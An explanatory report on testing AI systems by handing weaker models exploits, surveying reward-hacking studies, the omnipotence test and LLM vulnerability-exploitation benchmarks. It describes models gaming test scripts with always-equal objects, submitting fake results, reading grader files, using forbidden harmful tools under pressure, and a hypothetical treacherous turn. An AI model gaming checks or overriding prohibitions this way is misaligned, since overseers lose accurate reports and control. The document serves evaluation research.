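# Does handing a model an exploit simulate a stronger model discovering it?

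## What does supplying an exploit stand in for?

Safety testers sometimes want to know how a future AI model will behave. One method is to give an existing model knowledge or access that only a more capable model could have obtained for itself, and watch what it does. Testers use this method to study loopholes in particular. A weak model may leave a loophole alone simply because it never notices it, in which case its not exploiting it is poor evidence of what a stronger model that notices the loophole would do.

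A coding agent, meaning a language model that can write files and run commands, might be asked to write a function that sorts a list. A test script calls the function and awards a point if the result equals the correct list. But Python lets an object define what counts as equal to it, so the function can return an object that compares as equal to anything, and the agent gets the point without sorting the list. If the agent would never think of this trick, a tester can describe it in the agent's instructions, run the task a few hundred times, and count how often the agent uses it. The tester hopes that a stronger agent, which would think of the trick unaided, would use it about as often.

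In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against a test script with this hole and two others, without telling the models about any of them. Early in training, the model in their worked example sorts the list. Later it returns the always-equal object, and by step 140 it acknowledges in its written reasoning that this does not solve the problem but that the tests will accept it.

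### Exploits, and failures that wait for capability

An exploit is a way to score well or reach a goal that a task's designers did not intend and would not accept. Using one to get a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. The "reward" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers or actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models also hack outside training, when something scores them, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts any action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function.

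*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases by where the fault lies. In some, the score is wrong, so an agent can follow the rules and earn points without achieving the task's purpose. In others, the score is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. The border is fuzzy because the score and the environment define the task together.

Some of these failures are capability-gated, meaning they appear only once a system is capable enough to find the loophole. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed this with small neural networks trained by RL in simulators. In one simulation, a network drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and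 never merged. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered the one left waiting, but it also lengthened the average commute.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four simulators. In five cases, performance on the true objective fell as capability grew, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change of behaviour, which they call a phase transition. Greater capability doesn't always cause this harm (in an Atari game, larger networks mostly just played better), but where a transition does occur, the trend among smaller models gives little warning of it. It would therefore be useful to see the behaviour before models are capable enough to discover the exploit themselves. A language model can be told about an exploit in text, whereas Pan's small networks couldn't be told about stopping on the ramp because they took in only the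 positions and speeds of nearby cars.

### Affordances and propensities

An affordance is something a system is in a position to do, given its tools, access and knowledge. The term entered AI auditing largely through *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, who use it for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. They distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, which excludes browsing the web if it knows how to browse but has no connection. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. For example, a model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers could open an online calculator. New affordances expand a system's contextual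 and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a model that has the ability to correspond by email but cannot use it until somebody connects the model to a mail system.

Propensity, as distinct from ability, is how often a model does something it is able to do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of chatbots that usually refuse harmful requests, although users who get around the refusal show that the chatbots could comply all along.

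Knowledge of a loophole fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Sharkey and colleagues place affordances in the environment but treat text in the prompt as part of the system. On their account, a model that can't hack computers may gain some hacking skill when its prompt contains the manual for an attack tool. Telling an agent about a flaw in its test script would then change what the system can do rather than its environment. This report uses a broader definition that includes knowledge, so the sentence in the prompt and the file on the disk both count as affordances, and a tester may use either for the same purpose.

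"Affordance amplification" means giving a model knowledge, access or tools it could not have obtained itself, to bring out behaviour that would otherwise need a more capable model. The phrase has no settled use in the literature. The nearest official term is "model elicitation". The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines this as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to attain. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise presents elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating a model.

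Elicitation in this sense aims to find the upper limit of what the tested model itself can do, while affordance amplification uses the tested model as a stand-in for another one. (The omnipotence test is a related thought experiment about whether a system would still be safe if nothing were beyond its power.) Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, compare the practice with biologists' use of model organisms. They identify the comparison's weak point, which is that biologists who study mice can also examine humans, whereas alignment researchers cannot inspect the future "target model" and do not know what it will look like. They therefore want the stand-in to have come about in roughly the way the target plausibly would, in the hope that what the two models have learned internally will also match.

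### How testers supply an exploit

The simplest way to supply an exploit is to describe it in the prompt. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, the model receives a multiple-choice question and is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. The model has nothing to discover and only has to choose whether to give that answer. Golechha and colleagues described three exploits in a coding agent's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before it starts) and asked the agent not to use them. They tried prompts ranging from subtle hints to complete code, and a detailed description in English led most consistently to hacking in the RL that followed.

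A hint in the prompt also lets experimenters check whether the model relied on it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained on maths problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. When the experimenters replace the leaked answer with a wrong one, a model that was copying it fails.

A tester can instead leave the exploit as a file in the working directory for the agent to find. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents a 50-megabyte service log and asked for the identifiers of certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a metadata file meant for the grader, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. Another task asked for a five-step machine-learning pipeline. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, inferred that the script never loads the trained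 model, and submitted made-up results with an empty model file.

Both files count as supplied exploits under the definition used here, so "the model had access to the exploit" can describe either case. But the files left the agents different amounts of work. Listing a directory takes no insight, whereas reading a checker and working out what it fails to check is a good part of finding a flaw.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, the tester teaches the model about an exploit by training it on a large number of invented articles, papers and blog posts that mention the exploit. Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 such documents, then ran RL on coding tasks with no mention of the exploits in the prompt. Before RL began, the models had learned about the exploits but mostly used them no more than they had before the fine-tuning, unless the prompt gave mild encouragement. During RL, both Olmo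 models hacked and both GPT-OSS models did not, although all four had learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits.

Finally, a tester can mix examples of the exploit into the training data, so that the model practises the exploit rather than only reading about it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked with a small model whose maths answers another language model judges. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. Without prompting or extra training, the small model produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses, across 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore replaced some of the 2,000 examples in a preliminary round of fine-tuning with worthless answers, giving each pattern 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set (6, 24 or 80 examples). They did this partly to see whether one can predict which pattern the model will exploit first.

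### The quantity the test measures

For a model to use an exploit that nobody has given it, two things must happen. The exploit has to come to the model in the course of its own search, reasoning or trial and error, and the model then has to use it. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(exploits) = P(finds) × P(uses, given found).

"Finds" here means only that the model comes up with the exploit, even if it sees nothing wrong with it. In the worked example from Beigi and colleagues, the model returns the always-equal object at around step 40 and believes the solution is correct.

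A test with a supplied exploit measures neither factor on the right. It measures a third quantity,

P(uses, given supplied),

and it measures this in a different model.

The difference can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose a stronger agent attempts the sorting task 1,000 times. It finds the flaw in 200 runs and uses it in 60 of those (30%), so it exploits the script in 6% of all runs. A weaker agent never finds the flaw, so it never hacks in 1,000 ordinary runs. When the tester tells the weaker agent about the flaw in every run, it uses the flaw in 300 of 1,000 runs (30%).

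The 30% figure is five times too high as a forecast of how often the stronger agent will hack. It is exactly right as an estimate of how often the stronger agent uses the flaw once it has found it, but only because the example's numbers were chosen to agree. If the weaker agent had used the supplied flaw in 60% of runs, or in 5%, the tester could not have told from the result alone that the estimate was wrong. Even with a correct 30%, the tester needs a separate estimate of P(finds) to calculate the overall rate.

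The two factors are also hard to recover from published hacking rates. Thaman found exploits in 13.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's runs and 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's, a model with the same architecture and pretraining but less RL. He presents the benchmark as a measure of propensity, but each rate is a product of both factors, because an agent has to find the metadata file or notice the checker's weakness before it can exploit it. R1-Zero may search more, be more willing to use what it finds, or both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which cites the same two rates as suggestive evidence, asks anyone reporting a hacking rate to state what opportunity the model had to inspect the tests or the scoring code. Readers need at least that information to separate the factors.

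Beigi and colleagues did try to observe P(finds) and P(exploits) separately. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and by what mechanism a wrong solution might pass. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The replies about mechanisms improved before hacking became frequent. When the experimenters switched to a reward without the flaw, hacking subsided, but the model could still explain the exploits on request, and it soon used them again once the flawed reward was restored. Evidently, a model can have an exploit available and, for a time, not use it. P(finds) and P(exploits) differ most in this situation, and supplying the exploit in a test is an attempt to bypass P(finds).

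The tester wants to know how likely the stronger model is to use an exploit it has found, but has only the probability that the weaker model uses an exploit it was given. Substituting the second probability for the first requires four premises.

1. The weaker model can carry the exploit out. If the agent understands the tip about equality but cannot write the Python for it, a low count reflects clumsiness and says nothing about restraint. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built settings in which the exploit takes little skill, so that they could compare propensities across weak and strong models, and they accept that such settings may miss the more complex hacks of the strongest ones.
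2. The supplied exploit is of the kind a stronger model would find. The tester has to pick something, and picks from the loopholes that people already know about. A stronger agent might pass over the equality trick and find a hole in the script that no tester has noticed.
3. Being told is equivalent to finding. The weaker agent reads about the flaw in its instructions, from someone who evidently knows of it. The stronger agent comes upon the flaw alone, partway through the work, perhaps after several honest attempts have failed.
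4. The stronger model would have the same reasons to use it. An agent that cannot sort the list has a motive for faking the result that a better programmer lacks, and the better programmer may care about different things altogether, having come out of different training.

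## Why might a supplied exploit be a fair substitute for greater capability?

The main argument for the substitution comes from a thought experiment about an all-powerful AI. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated in 2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks programmers to imagine that their AI knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. He argues that if the AI would then do harm, it already has a fault, and only its limited knowledge and power prevent the harm. He proposes that programmers treat any harmful behaviour predicted this way as a bug, at least in AI systems that will act in the real world.

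He compares the situation to rocket software. Suppose engineers at NASA discover that their code will crash and blow up the engines whenever four planets align. They would call this a major bug and fix it, even if they expected no such alignment for a hundred years. A correct program doesn't blow up the rocket under any alignment, and a crash in one odd case shows that the code mishandles some more general case.

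The safety of an AI that is harmless only because it lacks some fact or option likewise depends on somebody's guess about what it can't find out or do, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be very confident of such a guess. In one of his examples, programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one, which works only if the gain is slower than their reactions. He would rather have an AI that detects its own new capability and pauses until somebody approves its use. The AI passes the test if it uses unlimited power well, but it also passes if it stops and reports that something strange has happened.

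Supplying an exploit is a small, practical version of this test, since a tester can't give a model every fact but can give it one. The weaker agent in the sorting example is honest until a tester describes the always-equal object, which changes one thing the agent knows but not its training. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the agent had been honest because it didn't know about a feature of Python that a better programmer would know.

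### How likely are large differences in power?

A commenter on *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page on the wiki Arbital, questions whether a system must stay safe even if one part of it becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter, whom another contributor calls Paul, has in mind an AI made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems. He writes that such safety would be nice to have but is ambitious, and he doesn't expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed in normal operation. He therefore thinks the value of designing for them depends on how plausible they are. He anticipates the reply that if a system fails at some large difference, nobody should trust the real difference to be small enough, but he doesn't find this compelling where designers can say fairly precisely what size of difference is safe.

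The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a deliberately simple agent that shows the kind of failure at issue. One part of the agent has accurate beliefs as its only goal, and another part uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first part into reporting success.

Another contributor answers the objector by defending Yudkowsky's standard, under which a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of another. The system should detect the imbalance and either limit the stronger part or shut itself down. The same contributor then asks what would keep the system safe if the imbalance did occur. A third contributor points out that Paul had claimed only that the imbalance was unlikely, not that the system would be safe if it happened. The two sides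 were partly answering different questions, namely whether the design has a fault and whether the fault will ever matter.

The objection applies directly to supplied exploits, because the tester creates an imbalance on purpose. The agent knows something that only a much better programmer would have worked out, but its judgement hasn't improved. If knowledge and judgement usually improve together, this combination might rarely occur outside the test, though a coding agent with web access could read about the equality trick on a forum. The answer given in the thread, that the agent should cope with the imbalance anyway, is enough for a tester looking for faults, but not for one who wants to predict a stronger model's behaviour, because the stronger model may not have the same imbalance.

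### Finding a fault and making a forecast

Yudkowsky presents the omnipotence test as a rule for designers. It falls under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a proposed design rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. One bad choice is enough to fail this standard, so the coding agent fails whether it uses the supplied trick in 3 of 1,000 runs or in 300. A tester making a forecast, however, mostly wants to know how often the agent uses the trick.

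Yudkowsky does find a use for forecasts. He writes, both there and in *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), that the first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to hurt people however much power it has. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are the second line in case the first fails. Designers of such barriers need realistic estimates of the AI's powers, which the omnipotence test doesn't produce.

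The notation in Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page about why an AI might behave well while weak and badly later, helps show how far the argument for substitution goes. U is the measure by which an AI ranks outcomes, and V is the value that people place on them, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI. The AI picks the plan with the highest expected U from those it can think of. The page calls it "more options, more problems" when the plan it picks from a short list has an expected V above zero, but the plan it picks from a longer list has one below zero. In the page's main example, programmers build an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later, with the same goal but more options, it can give people heroin.

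A supplied exploit makes the list longer by one. Call the honest plan h and the exploit e. If the agent abandons h once it hears of e, then

E(U | e) > E(U | h),

where E is the agent's own expectation. Now take a stronger agent that ranks outcomes by the same U and expects the same results from both plans. However many other plans it can think of, it will never choose h, because e is also on its list and ranks higher. For agents of this kind, a single test shows that the old honest behaviour will not survive the discovery of the exploit, which is a lot to learn from a weak model.

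But the stronger agent might not choose e either. Its longer list of plans may include a better honest one, such as a quick and correct sort that the weaker agent couldn't write, or an exploit nobody has thought of. Language models also don't choose as consistently as a strict maximiser, which would use the trick every time or never if it ranked one plan above the other. In the earlier invented example, the weaker agent used it in 30% of runs.

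The assumption that U stays the same is also a large one. The omnipotence test doesn't need it, since that test is about the same program with more power. A stronger model is usually a different program, from a different training run. So a bad result with a supplied exploit reveals a fault in the tested model, and perhaps in the way its developers trained it. The developers then have good reason to fix their training method before using it again, even if they can't say how often the next model would have exploited anything. The *Context disaster* page makes a related point with an example about barrels. Random draws from barrel A can give statistical guarantees about barrel A but not about barrel B, although we may learn something about B from them if the two are similar.

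Researchers can forecast the behaviour of stronger models to some extent, but this seems to take much more data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on datasets they had designed or adapted, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the training had increased any of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. They fitted a statistical forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, with datasets it had not seen. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the forecaster assigned the higher probability to the right case about 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and leading language models that were only prompted with the question scored between 48% and 65%.

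The forecaster also did better than language models that saw a table of how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. It relied heavily on an AI auditor's reading of the training data, and a test with a supplied exploit involves no such reading. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, not RL, where much reward hacking arises. They also forecast only whether a failure will become noticeably more common, not how common it will be.

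### A fragment of what a stronger model would know

An omniscient agent would know how to carry out an exploit, that the designers didn't intend it, and what harm it would do. The coding agent may know only that an always-equal object passes the test. It might take the tip in its instructions as a colleague's advice about how the team does things. If so, using the trick shows a misunderstanding rather than disregard for what anyone wants.

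This affects the search for faults as well as the forecast. An agent whose U is exactly V, so that it cares about just what people care about, could still choose e while believing that e will please them, and drop it on learning otherwise. Such an agent would pass the real omnipotence test but fail the small version, where it lacks the knowledge that would have stopped it. Before calling a bad result a fault in the agent's aims, a tester needs some evidence that the agent knew the exploit was unwelcome.

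More knowledge could also make behaviour worse. In the story about smiles, the AI understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin. It therefore behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it, which Arbital calls a treacherous turn. A weaker model given only an exploit wouldn't have this reason to hold back at first, or a plan to misbehave later.

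Testers can narrow the gap by supplying more of the missing knowledge. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities they currently lack. It gave agents simulated tools for tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (such as an AI copying itself or gathering resources). Each agent had a permitted tool and a harmful one, and its instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish the task only by using the forbidden one. Up to twelve increasingly urgent messages then pressed it to finish.

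By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. Yet when the experimenters asked about these tools, the models described them as unsafe more than 99% of the time. Ignorance of the harm therefore can't fully explain why the models made bad choices with supplied capabilities. This is good evidence for using such tests to find faults.

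The same experiments give much less support to the forecast. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the descriptions and warnings were unchanged. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". This suggests that a model can have the relevant facts in its prompt and still give them little weight. Both rates are worrying for o4-mini, but the test doesn't show which one a stronger model's rate would be closer to. Sehwag and colleagues also found that propensity was only weakly related to general capability, so a tester can't predict the next model's rate by adjusting either figure for greater capability.

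### Testing before the failure is costly

Supplying exploits also has a practical advantage over waiting for a model that finds them by itself. Testers who wait first see the failure in a model capable enough to do damage with it, and the sudden changes of behaviour that Pan and colleagues found suggest that earlier models may give little warning. The *Context disaster* page describes what an early warning could look like. An AI built to produce smiles might gain some weak new option, such as drawing smiling faces with a marker pen. If it takes the option, the programmers learn that its goal is wrong while the consequences are still trivial, provided that they take the behaviour seriously. A tester who supplies an exploit gives the model such an option deliberately.

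Problems are also harder to fix after the fact. Chen and colleagues argue that repeated safety training in response to discovered failures is slow and expensive, can overfit to the tests that revealed them, and may teach a model to hide its misalignment. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that developers could lose control of a powerful misaligned model while still training it or using it internally. Tests of the finished model might then come too late.

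Barnett and Thiergart are nevertheless sceptical of evaluations, mainly because tests of present models can't show that future ones will be safe. AI companies' safety frameworks tend to assume that milder "precursor" abilities will appear some time before dangerous ones. But both could appear together without warning, for example if a single improvement produces them. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software security flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

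They see a similar limit in honeypots, situations where an AI could apparently do harm without anyone detecting it. Bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates misalignment, but good behaviour is never robust evidence of alignment, partly because a sophisticated system might recognise the test. This is a strong reason not to use a supplied exploit to conclude that a future model will behave well. If the coding agent declines the equality trick, the tester has learned only how it responds to one exploit described in one way, and the agent may have guessed why the tester mentioned it.

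This objection counts much less against using bad results as early warnings. If an agent uses the exploit despite knowing that it's unwelcome, the developer can change the training method now. If a stronger model would have behaved well anyway, the false alarm leads to some unnecessary work.

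## How far apart are finding an exploit and carrying it out?

Most tests for reward hacking record only whether the agent cheated, so they rarely check whether the weaker model can carry out the supplied exploit or whether a stronger model would have found a similar one. Software security offers better evidence, because researchers there often score finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, and they have done so for models of very different strength.

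A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let somebody do what its designers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working way of using it. In a zero-day test, the agent has to find the flaw itself. In a one-day test, it gets a description of the flaw, as an attacker would once the flaw is public but before everybody has installed the fix. The agent is instructed to attack in both tests, so they measure its ability but reveal little about its propensity to attack without being told to.

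### Early results: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents on 15 real flaws in websites, Python packages and other software. Given descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and it succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the descriptions.

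A tester who had used GPT-3.5 as a stand-in to forecast what GPT-4 could do, and had given it every description, would have been badly misled, because none of the attacks would have succeeded. GPT-3.5 had the information it needed but couldn't act on it, apparently because it was much worse at using tools.

Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. One of their results complicates this. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, yet it exploited only one of those five. In the notation used earlier, with "succeeds" in place of "uses" because the agent was always trying, the estimates are

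P(finds) = 5/15,
P(succeeds, given found) = 1/5,
P(succeeds, given supplied) = 13/15.

The sample is tiny, but the last two numbers are far apart and come from the same model, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. Supplying the flaw made GPT-4 look much better at exploitation than it was with flaws it had found alone. The descriptions probably contained details that GPT-4 hadn't worked out, and they also showed which of its suspicions was correct. The agent took about as many actions without a description (21 on average) as with one (24), so when it had to search for the flaw, it had fewer actions left for the attack.

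*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test with 40 critical flaws in web applications. It used GPT-4o in three agent programs, which let a model plan and use tools. The agents exploited at most 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The paper's introduction assigns the 13% to the one-day setting, so the exact gap is uncertain. The flaw descriptions in the one-day setting were brief, and the agents still had to explore the application before they could use them.

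### Which step is harder for the models of 2026?

By 2026, the best agents could both find an exploit and carry it out without help. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), a preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), rates the published evidence up to early November 2026 and treats discovery and validation separately. Discovery means reporting real flaws without being pointed to a candidate. Validation means confirming that a candidate is real and proving it, for example with a working exploit. The preprint finds that agents have done both autonomously and about as accurately as experts, even with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some agents have also chosen their own targets, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

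These ratings don't show which step is harder. Lbath and colleagues define accuracy as the share of an agent's reported results that hold up, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed in real software. An input that only triggers a flaw can also count as proof, and it may be much easier to produce than an attack that takes control of the program.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured the gap between triggering a flaw and taking control. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, each with a short description and the code change that fixed it. They graded each attempt in stages, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code almost every time. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the flaws and gained some control inside the engine's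 protected area with 12, but never got out of it. None of the eight completed an attack in the main experiment, though GPT-5.5 completed one when run in OpenAI's own agent program. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, completed 18.

The gap between models was similar on a broader set of targets. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They gave agents a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and switched off the standard defences. With a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. The other four models exploited between 4 and 15 each. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score could be well below 898.

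Anthropic's own reports describe the same change. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero. The company said the exploits Claude did write for Mozilla's Firefox browser were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences. A month after the remark about Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was far better at developing exploits.

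In a report on building exploits from published fixes, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic argues that a shortage of expertise no longer limits this step much, because Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes (44%). Its share in *ExploitBench* was also 44% (18 of 41), so even the strongest model in these tests failed with more than half of the browser flaws it was shown.

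Whether finding an exploit or carrying it out is harder depends on the target as well as the model. For attacks on browsers and operating systems, exploitation was the harder step for most models in the first half of 2026, though the strongest models had closed a good part of the gap. For web applications, most agents improved substantially when *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave them the addresses of the vulnerable pages, which suggests that they had been struggling to find the right place to attack.

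Many exploits in reward-hacking tests are more like the web flaws. The always-equal object takes a few lines of Python once someone has thought of it, so describing it supplies most of what the weaker agent lacked. A description would supply much less of what the agent lacked if the exploit took hours of skilled work to carry out.

### How much of the exploit does the tester supply?

A tester can supply anything from a hint to finished code. The table shows the possibilities for the sorting task.

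| What the tester supplies | Example | What this replaces | What is left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | "The test script can be fooled." | Suspecting that there is anything to look for | Finding the flaw and a way to use it |
| Where it is | The line that compares the two lists | The search | Seeing why the line is weak, and using it |
| How to use it | An object can define what counts as equal to it | Devising the method | Writing the code, and correcting it if it fails |
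| A finished tool | Code for an always-equal object | Nearly all of the work | Choosing to run it, and adapting it if it doesn't fit |

Even in a zero-day test, the agent is told that a flaw exists. *CVE-Bench* instructs the agent to exploit a vulnerability in a given application and lists eight outcomes that count as success. An agent asked only to sort a list has no such reason to look for a hole in the test script. It could be much less likely to find one than a zero-day score suggests, even if it searches just as well when told to.

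Knowing where a flaw is can save a lot of searching, but further hints may add less. When *AgentCyberRange* told agents the type of flaw as well as its address, the further gains were smaller and less consistent. An agent can know the type of flaw and still fail to turn it into a working attack.

General-purpose tools also give agents limited help. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), adding professional security tools raised the number of known flaws that agents found from 1 to 4 in one application and from 3 to 6 in another. The agents tested pages haphazardly and couldn't stay logged in through longer sequences of steps. Agents that followed a written, structured version of professional testers' method had detection rates above 50%, about four times those of agents with equivalent tools but no such method. Even with a method, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost track of the task in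 longer runs and began testing pages at random. These results concern finding flaws, but they suggest that a tester who supplies a tool shouldn't assume that the agent can use it well.

A finished exploit avoids most of these difficulties, as the ready-made harmful tools in Sehwag and colleagues' experiments did. But it also hides the work a stronger model would have done to build it. For one V8 flaw, Wang and colleagues supplied an input that crashed a debugging version of the engine but caused only a harmless error in the normal one. GPT-5.4 worked out what the error depended on and found a variation that did affect the normal version. When its first attempt to read the protected file then failed, it changed its approach. A weaker agent given the final code might repeat the success without being able to do any of this.

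The difference would matter once the conditions changed. Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The four weakest models failed on all of theirs.

Stronger models also keep trying for longer. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its roughly 15 successes in the first half hour, even with a six-hour limit, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Other models often gave up early because they had judged the flaw unusable. In a test for reward hacking, an agent that gives up early could look honest, because it might try the supplied exploit, get an error message and go back to sorting the list. Testers should therefore count attempts to use the exploit as well as successes.

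Encouragement doesn't reliably make up for a lack of persistence. In a second version of their experiment, Lee and Brumley had their software send reminders to agents that seemed stuck or were about to stop. GPT-5.5 then gained some control of the engine with 22 flaws, up from 13. But Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws to 8, and more of its runs ended early in technical failures. Mythos Preview completed 16 attacks, down from 18.

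### Agents that choose a different exploit

One agent program in *CVE-Bench*, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without a description of the flaw than with one. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without a description, it could discover flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones described. A description may therefore hold an agent back by directing it to a flaw that is harder to exploit. Even with a description, though, an agent can still find another way in. In the case that Zhu and colleagues examine most closely, AutoGPT had a description of a flaw in a payroll program but broke in through a different flaw in the login form. They consider the login flaw easier to find because the form is the main entry point to the rest of the site.

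Tools can influence the choice too. T-Agent, another of the three programs, had software that automatically tests for a common kind of database flaw. Database access made up 68% of T-Agent's zero-day successes and none of AutoGPT's. A tester who supplies such a tool may learn what the tool is good at rather than what the agent would have tried without it.

In *ExploitGym*, stronger models broke into many more targets through flaws other than the ones they were given. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 targets it broke into, and GPT-5.5 did it in 90 of 210. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw couldn't be used and searched elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that agents may already have known about some of the flaws in older software, so some of these may not be discoveries. GLM-5.1, a weaker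 model, broke into only 11 targets but used a different flaw in 7 of them.

For this reason, counting how often an agent uses a supplied exploit can understate how often it cheats. Suppose a tester describes the equality trick to a strong agent, which then finds and uses an easier exploit against the script. If the tester checks only for always-equal objects, the agent will seem to have declined to cheat. The tester needs to look for all unintended ways of passing, which is harder because nobody has a complete list of them.

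Strong models may also differ in which exploits they would choose. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded with 91 of the supplied flaws, but another 56 were exploited only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models attack in different ways. If so, correctly guessing what one model would exploit would only partly predict what the other would.

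### Do models find the loopholes that people already know?

Testers have to pick from known exploits, so it would be reassuring if models mostly found those same exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from laws and regulations, where loopholes have a documented history.

The researchers took 32 real sets of rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes, removed those amendments, and turned each set into a simulation. A language model read the rules and the scoring criteria and proposed strategies in plain English. A second model worked out what each strategy would lead to and gave it a score, which determined the RL reward. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the software added a rule against that exploit and training continued.

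Liu and colleagues used the removed amendments as an answer key. On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes those amendments had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. After removing near-duplicates, they found that 12.8% of the strategies matched none. Most of what the model found was therefore already known, which is encouraging for a tester who has to choose from known loopholes. Without the RL training, the same model matched 54% of the amendments just by generating a large number of strategies, so a lot of the known loopholes were easy to find.

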